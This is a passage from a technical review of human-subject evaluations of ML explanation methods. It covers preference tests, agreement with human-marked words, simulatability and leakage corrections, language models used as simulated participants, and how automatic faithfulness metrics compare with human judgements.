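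An evaluator comparing only two methods can show people both explanations side by side and ask which they prefer. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this in *Can I Trust You More?* for LIME and their own method, Mahé, which also scores groups of words. For the sentence "The movie makes absolutely no sense", Mahé can treat *absolutely* and *no* as one negative unit. Five workers judged each of 40 sentences, and no worker judged more than four. A majority preferred Mahé's explanation for 26 of the sentences (65%).

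The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test based on a normal approximation. An exact two-sided test gives 0.08, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The choice of sentences also favored Mahé. Tsang and colleagues used only sentences in which Mahé had found a group of interacting words, as it had in over 95% of them. The group's score also had to have the opposite sign from LIME's scores for the same words. In such sentences, scoring words separately is most likely to look wrong, as with *not* and *bad* in "not bad". They also left out sentences that the model had misclassified. This is a sensible way to test whether people notice the difference, but it can't show how often they would prefer Mahé in general. If only a fifth of sentences met the conditions and people had no preference about the rest, the overall figure would be 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53%.

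Preference tests can detect differences that separate ratings miss. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of written explanation on customer data and medical data. One kind cited the five most informative features, and the other cited five that were both informative and easy for people to understand. When 59 participants rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the second kind scored higher by 1.03 points on the customer data and 0.08 on the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. When 60 other participants chose between pairs, their estimated probability of preferring the second kind was 64.5% on the customer data and about 71.5% on the medical data, and both results were significant.

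Part of the reason may be that some people give high ratings to everything. Differences between participants accounted for 55% and 80% of the variance in ratings that the type of explanation did not explain. In a direct choice, even a generous rater has to pick one explanation over the other. But the questions also differed, as the scale covered several aspects of quality, while the choice was about which explanation participants understood better.

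The medical result shows the danger of treating preference as a test of faithfulness. The task was to predict whether someone smokes. The less popular explanations could cite serum creatinine and Gtp, a liver enzyme, while the more popular ones could cite age and weight instead. Each kind of explanation came from a separate model trained on the features it cited, so both could be faithful. But if two methods explained the same model and that model relied on creatinine, people might well prefer the explanation that wrongly named weight.

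### Comparing selections with the words people marked

Evaluators can also collect human judgements once and reuse them for every method. People read the full text and mark the words that justify its label, and the evaluator measures how well each method's selection matches the marks. ERASER provides such marks for its datasets.

The usual score is token F1, which treats the words a person marked as the known relevant features. If a person marked 20 words in a review and six of L2X's ten words are among them, precision is 6/10, recall is 6/20 and F1 is 0.40. Even if all ten were among them, F1 would be only 0.67, because recall can't exceed one half.

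ERASER also scores overlap between passages. It divides the number of words that two passages share by the number that appear in either, and counts a match if the result is more than 0.5. If the marked passage is "boring and way too long", selecting "way too long" gives 3/5, which is a match. Selecting *boring* and *long* as separate words gives 1/5 for each, so neither matches, although both are in the passage. The passage score therefore suits methods that select phrases or sentences, while token F1 suits L2X's scattered words better.

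For methods that rank words, Sun and colleagues use average precision. They add up the precision at each rank where a word people marked appears, then divide by the number of marked words. If people marked two words and a method ranks them first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. They include a random baseline, as in their sufficiency test.

Agreement scores are hard to interpret without a random baseline. On ERASER's film reviews, LimitedInk had the highest F1 of four methods, 0.34, with a recall of 50%. But this version selected half the words, and a random half of a review would also contain, on average, half of the words people marked. On three of ERASER's other datasets, recall was below the share of words selected, probably because the underlying language model reads only the start of a long text and can't select marked words that come after it. A fair random baseline would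 select words only from the part the model reads.

People may also stop marking words once they have marked enough to justify the label. If a review contains thirty negative words, an annotator might mark ten and a selector might pick ten others, which gives an F1 of zero. The selector's words could still convince a reader and be faithful to the model.

Sun and colleagues rightly treat agreement with the words people marked as separate from faithfulness. In their experiments, explanations made of pairs of words or phrases agreed more with those marks than single-word explanations did, but the single-word explanations had better comprehensiveness.

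### What human accuracy shows

Asking people to name the label from ten selected words tests whether those words are enough for a person to identify it correctly. A faithful selection can fail this test because the model may rely on words, such as *Posting*, *Host* and *Re*, that don't help a reader identify the label.

People can also judge the label correctly from a selection that isn't faithful. Hsia and colleagues' word-counting selector would mostly pick words like *awful* and *superb*, so people would probably do very well with its selections. When Vo and colleagues used AIM to explain the positive label, it could select *superb*, *great* and *realistic* even from a review that calls a film slow and boring. Human accuracy therefore largely measures how clearly the selected words indicate a label that the selector already has or can infer.

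How accurately people can name the label from the selected words is worth measuring if the explanation is meant to give readers a quick summary of the evidence for that label. It is a poor test of whether the explanation describes the model, because people who can name the label from ten words may still be unable to predict what the model will do with another review.

### A protocol for the film reviews

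An evaluator could repeat L2X's test with better controls as follows:

1. **Choose the reviews before seeing any selections.** Draw 400 reviews at random from those the classifier got right and 100 from those it got wrong. Report the two groups separately, then weight them by 90% and 10% for an overall figure.
2. **Prepare four versions of each review.** Show L2X's ten words, ten random words, ten words from the word-counting selector, and the full review. Keep the ten words in their original order and neighboring words together, and hide the length of the gaps.
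3. **Show each worker a review only once.** Divide the workers into four groups and the reviews into four sets, and rotate the versions so that every group sees every version but never the same review twice. Mix the versions at random within each session.
4. **Write instructions that match the score.** Ask for the sentiment of the full review, and explain that a program chose the words. Give a few practice examples, but no feedback during the test, because workers could learn a selector's habits from it. Require a positive or negative answer and ask for confidence separately, as Shen and colleagues did with a five-point scale. This avoids the problem of neutral answers without losing the information they contain.
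5. **Check attention.** Include a few items with obvious answers, such as a list that contains *worst*, *awful* and *waste*. Decide in advance how many mistakes will exclude a worker, and report the number excluded. Shen and colleagues also admitted only workers with at least 3,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%. Neither precaution will catch a worker who pastes the words into a chatbot.
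6. **Report agreement between workers.** If two workers agree on 85% of reviews and each answers "positive" half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If agreement is low among workers who passed the attention checks, the selected words are probably ambiguous.
7. **Set the sample size from the smallest difference that matters.** For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85%, the evaluator needs about 900 reviews per method if the methods use different reviews. If they use the same reviews and only one of the two methods succeeds on 15% of them, about 470 are enough. Extra workers make the score for each review more reliable, but they can't replace extra reviews.
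8. **Analyse individual answers.** Give the average accuracy of single workers as well as the accuracy of the majority, and score both against the model's label and the true label. Use a statistical model that allows for differences between workers and between reviews, as Rossberg and colleagues did for participants and examples.

If three workers judge each version of each review, this takes 4 × 500 × 3 = 6,000 answers, or 120 workers judging 50 reviews each.

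## Testing whether explanations help people predict the model or decide better

In a test of understanding, people predict the model's output, including its mistakes. Someone who judges sentiment perfectly would already predict about 90% of the labels from L2X's film-review classifier, so an explanation could raise their score by at most about ten points. If the classifier got half of the test reviews wrong, the same person would score 50% and could improve only by learning how the classifier behaves.

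Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output with the help of an explanation. There are two ways to test it:

- **Forward simulation:** the person predicts the model's output on an input.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after an edit, such as replacing *boring* with *slow*.

Both need a control condition in which people do the same task without explanations. The result is the gain, meaning accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. A high score in the control condition leaves little room for a gain, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide by the largest gain possible:

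normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 70% to 79% and a rise from 90% to 93% both give 30%. The second figure is less reliable because a one-point error in the higher accuracy changes it by ten points, compared with three for the first.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of either a classifier for short reviews of films or one that used census records to estimate whether a person earned over $50,000. The methods were LIME, Anchors, Decision Boundary, Prototype and Composite. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction changes, Prototype shows a similar training example, and Composite combines the other four methods.

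The forward test had four stages:

1. Study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Students never saw explanations for the inputs whose outputs they had to predict. LIME's explanations include the predicted probability, which would give the answer away. True positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives were equally common, so guessing the true label didn't help. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an edited input twice, the second time with an explanation of its output for the original input. The edit changed the output in about half the cases.

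The table shows gains in percentage points with 95% margins of error. The last two columns regroup the responses from the first two.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
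| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 gains are statistically significant: LIME on census records and Prototype in the counterfactual test. That is weak evidence, since about one in 20 would be significant by chance if no method worked. Prototype is also a classifier in its own right, so we can learn little from its gain about explaining an existing model. Participants always saw the explanations in the second round, so part of any gain could come from practice. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have measured the effect of practice.

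The results don't show that the other methods failed either. LIME's gain on film reviews could be as high as ten points.

Students' ratings of the explanations did not reliably indicate how much the explanations improved their accuracy. On film reviews, they rated LIME highest, at 4.8 out of 7, but it raised their accuracy by only an estimated one percentage point. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

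In one of the failures, the classifier gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and Anchors explained the label with the single word *bittersweet*. The edit replaced that word and two others, and the label changed to negative. Anchors' explanation covers only sentences that contain *bittersweet*, so it didn't help predict the change. L2X's ten words have the same limitation, since they don't show what the classifier would do without them.

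### When the explanation gives away the answer

Some forward tests show people the explanation of the same input for which they have to predict the model's output. If the highlighted words are *awful*, *worst* and *waste*, people can answer "negative" without learning anything about the classifier. The problem resembles encoding, except that people can read the clue.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. An observer predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. The explanation "leaks" if the observer gets the answer right from the explanation alone. The score is then

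LAS = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations),

where each gain is accuracy with both minus accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and 20 don't, and the observer's accuracy from the input alone is 60% in both groups. With the explanations, accuracy rises to 95% in the leaking group and falls to 55% in the other. The ordinary gain, which weights each group by its size, is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points. LAS weights the groups equally, so it is (35 − 5) / 2 = 15 points.

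In L2X's human test, workers named the classifier's label from ten selected words for 84.4% of reviews. A labelling test counts that as success, but by this definition about 84% of the selections leaked. Leakage isn't a fault in itself, and human-written explanations often leak too. Hase, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 85% of them leak in a set of common-sense questions, and 97% in a set of sentence pairs.

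The correction can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, explanations from a network that both answered and explained let the observer predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for human-written explanations. But the network's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human-written ones.

But the correction is only partial, because the comparison within the leaking group is still between seeing the answer and not seeing it. Explanations that only stated the label would always leak, leaving the other group empty and the score undefined. When nearly all explanations leak, the few that do not leak still determine half the score, so it becomes noisy.

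The observer in these experiments was T5, a language model. As a check, three authors took its place for 600 items and agreed with it about leakage on 78% of them. Explanations corrected T5's prediction on 159 items, but corrected the human observer's prediction on only 50 of those.

It is better to avoid leakage than to correct for it, either by explaining some inputs and testing people on others, as Hase and Bansal did, or by using a counterfactual test. People in a counterfactual test already know the model's original output, so an explanation that only hints at that output gives them no new information.

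### Spotting errors in an unfamiliar script

People often want an explanation so that they can decide whether to accept a prediction. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested whether explanations help with this decision, using 98 English speakers and a network that classifies handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The participants didn't know the script, so they couldn't read the digits themselves.

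Each participant judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong. Next to each image were three training examples of the digit that the network had predicted. Ford and Keane randomly assigned participants to one of two groups, which differed in how the examples were chosen:

- The comparison group saw the nearest neighbors, meaning the examples that the network represented most similarly to the image.
- The other group saw examples chosen by feature importance. The method finds the regions of an image that matter most for each digit, then picks the examples that are closest to the digit's typical shape in those regions.

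The explanations were therefore whole examples, and participants never saw the selected features themselves.

| Outcome | Chosen by feature importance | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = correct) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Right judgements | 70% | 65% |
| Wrong judgements | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per image | 12.9 | 15.7 |

The new method made people more suspicious of wrong predictions without making them doubt correct ones. It made no significant difference to trust, satisfaction or how helpful people found the examples. The 95% confidence interval for the five-point improvement in correct judgements, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 points, so the benefit could be very small.

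Every group saw examples, so the experiment can't show whether either method is better than no explanation. The formula for ranking examples uses the predicted digit but not the image being explained. If it ranks all the training images of that digit, as Ford and Keane describe, then all images given the same label came with the same three examples. The benefit may then come from showing people what the digit normally looks like, which requires no information about how the network processed the image. Adding a group that saw one standard picture of each digit would test this.

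### Choosing a model and deciding together with one

In another test, people choose the better of two models. Suppose two newsgroup classifiers have the same accuracy on held-out posts, but one relies on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". If the explanations help, people who see them should choose the other classifier more often than a control group that sees the same predictions without explanations. The evaluator can confirm which classifier is better by testing both on posts from a different collection. The test needs many pairs of models, because 500 people choosing between the same two provide evidence about only that pair.

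Improving a model is a harder task. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 70 healthcare professionals used a dashboard to edit a model's training data. The retrained models were more accurate when the dashboard combined information about the data with feature importance and decision rules than when it offered only one or the other.

A test of decisions that a person and a model make together needs two baselines. Comparing the team with the model alone shows whether involving a person is worthwhile, and comparing it with a team that has no explanations shows whether the explanations helped. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included both. In the study, 320 lay users judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and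 some also saw a heatmap of important pixels. The model-only baseline accepted every label above a fixed confidence threshold.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the model alone made the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only its confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. On photographs of dog breeds, which most people know less well, the model alone was right 81.1% of the time, and people working with it did worse, with or without heatmaps.

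The most revealing condition was a heatmap that marked the most prominent object in the photograph without using the classifier. People shown this heatmap also outperformed the classifier alone by roughly six to eight points on ImageNet. On a harder set of images, some altered to fool the classifier, people scored 72.1% with this heatmap, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no heatmap.

Such a heatmap works as a placebo. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, warns that most experiments don't check beforehand whether their explanations are faithful, so they may measure only a placebo effect. A placebo condition is a good precaution even after such a check, because people may look more carefully whenever any part of an image is highlighted.

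### Language models in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 variations of a simulation test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. The explanations described text classifiers using broader concepts instead of single words. They clearly helped when the classes had names like "Class_0", but made no detectable difference when the classes had real names, such as "Surgeon", probably because GPT-4o-mini could then do the task without them. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the explanation methods the same way.

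Prior knowledge also affected a test of agentic explanation, in which a language model runs explanation tools on another model and describes the results. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) added a step that checks each claim in a draft explanation by editing the input and running the explained model. To score an explanation, an evaluator model uses it to make five predictions about what the explained model will do after particular edits. The explained model then runs on the edited inputs, and simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

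For models that play a survival game, simulation accuracy rose from 0.20 with the best competing method to 0.46 with the new method. But the tests depend on the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests.

On three familiar tabular datasets, where chance is 0.5, a language model without tools scored 0.74, above the new method's 0.70. It could use general knowledge, such as the link between glucose and diabetes, that the explained models had also learned. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature and retrained the explained models, the language model's score fell to 0.60 in their table, or 0.68 in their text, while the new method scored 0.71. They didn't test whether people could predict the models' outputs from these explanations.

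Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave similar tasks to 28 people and to language models acting as judges. Both predicted a model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. With the explanation, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero with 700 answers per condition. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger judge and about 30 for the weaker one.

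The judges and the people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Different rules about guessing may explain part of the difference in gains. People always had to guess, but the judges could apparently decline, and without explanations the weaker judge got only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions right. An explanation that merely led it to guess more often would have raised its score.

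A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), is closer to feature selection. A judge predicted how three language models would answer a second question about a passage. Telling the judge which sentence had mattered most for the first answer raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Telling it the most important word changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 points. L2X selects ten words, which may help more than one, but the result is a reason to test whole phrases or sentences too.

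The same paper shows why an explanation from a different model is a useful control. One model's written reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the task. Mayne and colleagues used a similar control with 18 models, with other language models making the predictions. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

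Kenny and colleagues made the broadest comparison of language models with people, testing 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. They compared how people and language models rank the conditions, since the scores often differ. Suppose explanation A helps people five points more than explanation B, but a language model overstates A's benefit by 12 points and B's by 20, so it ranks B first. The ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the language model's errors for the two explanations differ by less than the true gap, so small differences are the hardest to reproduce.

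In the dashboard study, 12 of the 14 models' rankings of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five had confidence intervals entirely above zero. A positive correlation for a single model is weak evidence, because three of the six possible orders of three conditions correlate positively with any given ranking.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) found that language models could reproduce most of the conclusions of one study of explanations. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o didn't accurately simulate the behavior of 30 people. More capable models won't necessarily be better substitutes for people, since Hong and Roth's stronger judge needed the explanations less, and *UnexpectedParrots*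 (2026) notes earlier evidence that simulated participants can be unrealistically accurate.

For now, language models are useful for finding confusing instructions and dropping explanations that seem hopeless, but estimating how much an explanation helps people still requires human participants.

### A design that can detect a five-point gain

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether L2X's ten words help people predict the film-review classifier.

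1. **Conditions.** One group sees no explanations, one sees L2X's ten words highlighted in each review, and one sees ten words from Hsia and colleagues' word-counting selector, which serves as the placebo.
2. **Reviews.** Prepare 400 reviews, each with an edited version, before running either selector. Divide them equally according to whether the classifier was right about the original and whether the edit changes its label. The edits should read naturally. Some of Hase and Bansal's didn't, such as "vibrant with devoid events".
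3. **Assignment.** Randomly assign each person to one condition for the whole study, because anything people learn from explanations would carry over to a later round without them. Everyone first studies 16 other reviews with the classifier's labels, plus explanations in the two groups that get them. Each person then receives 40 test reviews, ten from each of the four categories.
4. **Outcome.** People see the original review, the classifier's label and the edited review, and predict the classifier's new label. Pay a bonus for each correct prediction, so that nobody gives their own opinion of the film instead. The main result is the average accuracy with L2X's words minus the average accuracy without explanations.
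5. **Sample size.** For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

   n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gain².

In the Kannada experiment, the share of correct judgements had a standard deviation of up to 12 percentage points between people. With a standard deviation of 12 points and a gain of 5 points, n is 91.

This formula ignores the possibility that an explanation might help a lot with one review and do harm with another. If the gain varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with only 40 reviews has a standard error of at least 20/√40 = 3.2 points, however many people take part. Detecting a five-point gain requires a standard error of 5/2.8, or 1.8 points. With 400 reviews, the variation between reviews contributes only 1.0 point to the standard error, and 132 people per group are enough.

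The three groups together need 396 people, who would make 15,840 predictions. If 10% fail the attention checks, the evaluator should recruit 440. The 20-point figure is an assumption, so the evaluator should check it in a pilot with real participants. If it holds, the margin of error on the gain will be about 3.5 points, compared with 8 to 13 points in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

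## How far human results agree with automatic scores

Automatic scores cost much less than human tests, so it would be convenient if the explainer that scores best on a metric also did best in human tests. An evaluator can check this for whole methods by ranking several explainers on the metric and on a human result, then comparing the two rankings. For single explanations, the evaluator can check whether those with better scores also get better responses from people. The two checks may give different answers. For example, a metric could correctly rank LIME above random words on average, yet be no use for predicting which LIME explanations will mislead a reader.

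Most studies include too few explainers to test whether human and automatic rankings of them agree. Two unrelated rankings match exactly by chance one time in six with three explainers, and one time in 24 with four.

### What the L2X and REAL-X results can show

In the L2X paper, ten selected words gave a post-hoc accuracy of 90.8% and a human accuracy of 84.4%, while one selected sentence gave 84.9% and 77.4%. Both accuracies were lower for the sentence, but two unrelated measures would move in the same direction half the time. The results also come from a single explainer, so they can't show whether the explainer with the highest post-hoc accuracy is also the one that serves people best.

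Vo and colleagues tested three explainers on film reviews. AIM ranked first, L2X second and LIME third on both post-hoc accuracy and human accuracy, as long as neutral answers count as failures.

Jethani and colleagues had four methods in their chest X-ray study. REAL-X came first both with the radiologists and on EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks. The other three methods came out in opposite orders:

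| Method | Radiologists' average rank (1 is best) | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BASE-X | 2.29 | 51.7% |
| INVASE | 2.85 | 52.3% |
| L2X | 3.57 | 54.0% |

Across all four methods, the rank correlation is only 0.2. But the reversal is weak evidence of a conflict. The test set had 300 images, so the 2.3-point gap between L2X and BASE-X is seven X-rays, and the margin of error on each accuracy is almost six points. About half of the X-rays in the dataset showed an enlarged heart, so guessing would score about 50%. On EVAL-X's other measure, AUROC, BASE-X scored higher than L2X, 0.595 to 0.581.

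EVAL-X therefore detected very little diagnostic information in any of these three methods' selections, and it can't rank them. The radiologists did distinguish between them, since the averages for BASE-X and L2X differ by 1.28 places and the published error on each is about 0.1. They may have preferred the least bad of several inadequate selections. The same method came first with both EVAL-X and the radiologists, which would happen by chance one time in four.

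### Highlighted words

Nguyen (2018) measured this agreement directly in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. The study used film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. It compared explanations from LIME, saliency, random word selection, and word omission, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in probability. One automatic score was the average fall in the label's probability as the top ten words are deleted one after another. The other was the switching point, the share of words that must be deleted before the predicted label changes.

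Crowdworkers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output, including its mistakes. They gave 7,200 answers on the newsgroup posts and over 8,000 on the film reviews. The automatic scores correlated moderately with the human results, and other factors also influenced people's judgements.

This is the most encouraging result of its kind, but the choice of explainers may account for much of it. These are the switching points for a neural network on film reviews, where lower is better:

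| Explainer | Words deleted before the label changes |
|---|---|
| Random words | 68.4% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 19.7% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6% |
| Word omission | 6.4% |
| Saliency | 6.4% |

Random words score far below everything else, and the last three explainers score almost the same. A moderate correlation could arise just because people do worse with random words, so it wouldn't show that the metric can be used to choose between two serious methods.

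Scores for single reviews also depend on the classifier's confidence. With saliency, the switching point had a rank correlation of 0.81 with confidence, because it takes more deletions to change a confident prediction. If people also find one-sided reviews easier to judge, the reviews with the worst scores will get the best human answers, which would hide a real agreement between the metric and people. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing different explainers on the same review.

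### Heatmaps

In their study of 320 lay users, Nguyen and colleagues compared three scores for the heatmaps people saw with how often those people correctly judged a classifier's label. The pointing game checks whether the heatmap's strongest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Intersection over union divides the area that the heatmap and the box share by the total area they cover. Weakly supervised localization draws a box around the heatmap's highlighted region and counts a success if its intersection over union with the human-drawn box is above 0.5.

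For Grad-CAM on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correlations between automatic scores and people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variance. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that most increase the predicted class's score.

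All three scores measure agreement with a human-drawn box, so these results are not evidence about deletion tests or other measures of faithfulness, though they are often taken as evidence against automatic metrics in general. Human accuracy was also measured very coarsely. In the ImageNet experiment, 161 people judged 30 photographs each. Their answers were spread over 450 photographs and five conditions, so each photograph got about two answers per condition, and accuracy on it could usually be only 0%, 50% or 100%.

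People did best when they saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. They were right 76.1% of the time on a mixture of ordinary and altered ImageNet images, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. An overlap score can't rate the three photographs, so no ranking of heatmaps could have identified them as the most helpful display.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to what faithfulness metrics are supposed to measure. Participants studied a classifier's predictions with heatmaps, then predicted its output on new images without heatmaps. The study had 1,150 participants across three tasks, with about 30 in each condition. The table shows accuracy relative to a group that trained without heatmaps, so 1.00 means no benefit. The control heatmap marks eye-catching regions without using the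 classifier.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

None of the faithfulness metrics predicted when a method would be useful. Two measures of how hard a heatmap is to read were better predictors. One was the heatmap's complexity, and the other was how hard it was to tell what in the highlighted region mattered.

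The human results also differ between tasks, so a metric that gives each method one fixed rank can't match people on every task. Grad-CAM is best on huskies and worst on ImageNet, and the rank correlation between those two columns is about −0.9. No method helped on ImageNet, where the classifier misclassified half of the images, so the order in that column may be mostly noise. Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method, but a simple average of the three columns puts Grad-CAM slightly ahead, 1.11 to 1.09.

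Two more papers report the same kind of mismatch. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), the automatic metrics did not rank the methods consistently or reflect how useful the explanations were to people. Biessmann and Refiano (2021) reach the same conclusions in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*. The two papers may describe the same experiments, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

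### Eight versions of Shapley values

Shapley values depend on what replaces the features treated as unknown. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight choices of replacement in 3,735 case reviews. Only some of the cases concerned fraud; the others came from two credit datasets, an income dataset and a maternal health dataset. Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts.

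For each case, people saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The last three columns below are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the same level as without explanations for accuracy and confidence, and the average over all explanations for clarity.

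| What replaces unknown features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Means | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from real records | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Real values, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
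| Values from similar records | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual values | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Records with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The version that scored best on the deletion test was the least clear to people, and the one that scored best on the insertion test was the second least clear. Across the eight versions, the rank correlation between score and clarity is about −0.4 for deletion and −0.7 for insertion, with better scores ranked higher. With only eight versions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant, so we can't conclude from these results that better scores go with less clarity.

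Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also analysed single cases, allowing for the case's difficulty and the participant's experience. None of the metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

One likely reason is that people saw only part of what the metrics scored. The deletion test used the full list of Shapley values, which has 54 entries in the fraud data, while people never saw more than four. Two lists with the same first four entries could have produced the same chart, even if the rest differed greatly. A fairer test would score only the features people saw.

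No version clearly improved accuracy, although several made people more confident. A useful gain remains possible because the estimates are imprecise. For the clearest version, the odds ratio was 1.19, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, the upper end of that interval would mean they were right about 84% of the time with them. A study that detects no gains in accuracy also can't show whether a metric predicts them.

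### Predicting human ratings with PASTA

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) presents PASTA, which is based on the idea that a model trained on human ratings might predict what people think of explanations if existing metrics don't. The ratings cover 21,100 explanations of image classifiers, produced by 20 methods. Five annotators answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale, giving 633,000 ratings. The first question addressed plausibility directly, asking whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class.

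All 24 annotators lived in India and were between 19 and 37 years old. The appendix lists 147 explanations per annotator, but the totals imply about 4,400 each.

These ratings allow a far more precise comparison with automatic scores than the earlier studies did. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the correlations between the six ratings and several versions of a faithfulness score ranged from −0.07 to 0.11. A correlation of 0.11, the highest for the first question, explains about 1% of the variance. With so many ratings, sampling error can't account for such low values.

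However, the faithfulness score barely distinguished the explainers. With ROAD's replacement values, Grad-CAM, EigenCAM and FullGrad scored 0.12, 0.12 and 0.11 on one classifier and 0.02 each on another. Scores this close don't give a clear ranking to compare with people's judgements.

A measure of instability, which records how much a heatmap changes when the evaluator adds noise to the image, did better. Its rank correlation with the first rating was −0.33, so people tended to prefer the more stable heatmaps. The correlation is modest, and the preprint calls it non-significant, but its p-value is far below any usual significance threshold.

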